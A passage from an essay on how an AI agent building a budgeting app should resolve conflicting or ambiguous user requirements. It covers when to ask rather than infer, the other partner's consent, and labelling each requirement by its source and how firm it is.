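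The reply is strongest where the text is clear. It doesn't help where two lines conflict or the text leaves something out, because an agent that "just follows the text" is guessing there too. The reply also doesn't rule out every use of other evidence. An agent could be free to suspect that "reduce total monthly spending" is wrong, and to tell Joan so, without being free to build something else, which would leave the decision to her.

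### Follow the text, ask, or infer

The conflict between Joan's lines about bank data and separate spending is a good test of what an agent should do. The simplest way to get her husband's figures onto her phone uses a company's server.

| Rule | What the agent does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the text | Looks for a design that satisfies both lines, and stops if there is none | It may treat the order of the lines as a ranking |
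| Ask | Describes the conflict and lets Joan choose | She may work out a ranking on the spot and follow the wording of the question |
| Infer | Concludes from her years of refusing to link accounts that privacy comes first | It may be wrong, and she may never learn that there was a choice |

Following the text works better here than it might seem, because the two phones could exchange totals directly over the home Wi-Fi, without a server. That satisfies both lines if "the phone" can mean either partner's phone, a natural reading for a household app. Under the new Model Spec, as Mowshowitz describes it, GPT should cover every reading of an ambiguous request if it can, and this design comes close.

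Suppose the direct link turns out to be unreliable. The agent then has to ask or infer, and a rough comparison of costs helps. It should ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that its best guess is wrong, *L* is what a wrong guess would cost Joan, and *c* is the cost of answering the question. Say the agent is 90 percent sure that she would give up the separate figures before using a server. If it's wrong, she will spend about five hours setting the app up again. The expected cost of guessing is 0.1 × 300 = 30 minutes, while a question takes her three, so it should ask. For the day of the weekly summary, the agent might have a 50 percent chance of being wrong, but changing the day takes 20 seconds. Guessing costs 10 seconds on average, which is less than it takes to read the question. That field should never have been compulsory.

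Some mistakes are also harder to undo than others. The agent can add the separate figures next week, but it can't recall bank data that has reached someone else's server. So it should keep the data where it is while it waits for an answer.

The formula assumes that there is already a right answer, which the agent could miss. If Joan has never ranked privacy against separate spending, asking her will lead her to form a ranking, and the conditions for legitimate formation apply. The agent should show her what each choice would look like, leave both boxes blank and let her say that she doesn't mind. It shouldn't ask about everything, because people who have just answered an assistant's questions check its work less.

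None of the three rules settles whether Joan may make this choice alone. Her husband's spending is his to share, and he hasn't seen the page. The agent needs his agreement before it collects anything, however confident it is about what Joan wants.

### Giving each line its own authority

Much of the difficulty comes from a format that gives every line the same authority. Mohanani and colleagues suggest marking each statement's importance and how much confidence it deserves, based on the evidence for it rather than how strongly someone insists on it. They would reserve "requirement" for statements that score highly on both.

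To judge that evidence, a later reader needs to know where each line came from. "Joan asked for this before seeing the draft" is a better reason to resist a shortcut than "the agent suggested this and Joan didn't object". The name on the saved file isn't enough to show this, so each line needs a label giving its source. The label should stay the same after minor edits, because a line the agent proposed is still the agent's proposal if Joan corrects its spelling.

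Firm limits need different treatment from provisional goals. OpenAI similarly gives its own rules different levels of authority. Mowshowitz explains that instructions at the highest level can come only from the Model Spec itself. Users can explicitly override user-level rules, and even hints from the context can override guidelines. Joan's page could label each item as a firm limit or a provisional goal. The agent would need her explicit permission to cross a firm limit, but it could propose changes to a provisional goal whenever it learned something relevant.

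| Line | Where it came from | Standing | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all bank data on our phones | Joan, before the draft | Firm | Before any change to where the app stores data |
| Warn me before a bill bounces | Joan's complaints, replacing the agent's line about spending | Firm | After the first month |
| Put 10 percent of income into savings | Agent's suggestion, which Joan adopted | Saving is hers, and the figure is provisional | Every three months |
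| Show each partner's spending separately | Agent's suggestion, with reasons Joan added later | On hold until her husband agrees | After both have tried it for a month |
| Send a summary every Sunday | Compulsory field | Provisional | After four unread emails |

The labels could also fail. If nothing discourages people from marking lines as firm, they may mark all of them, and readers still won't know which lines are open to change. The agent could ask what Joan would give up to keep each firm line, or limit her to three. Low-confidence labels may also confuse readers. Mohanani and colleagues ask how a designer should interpret a "requirement" marked as low confidence, and leave the question to future research. Plainer words, such as "trying this out", might work better.

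Reviews should be scheduled, and as with an advance directive, Joan should write down her goals afresh before she sees the old version. The agent should also choose the date carefully. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often plan to wait for a larger reward but take a smaller, immediate one as the moment approaches. If the agent asks Joan about her savings rate on payday, when she wants to spend the money, she may lower it each month and later regret it. It could instead ask in the middle of the month and apply any change from the payday after next. She could still save less, or nothing, if that preference lasted more than an evening.
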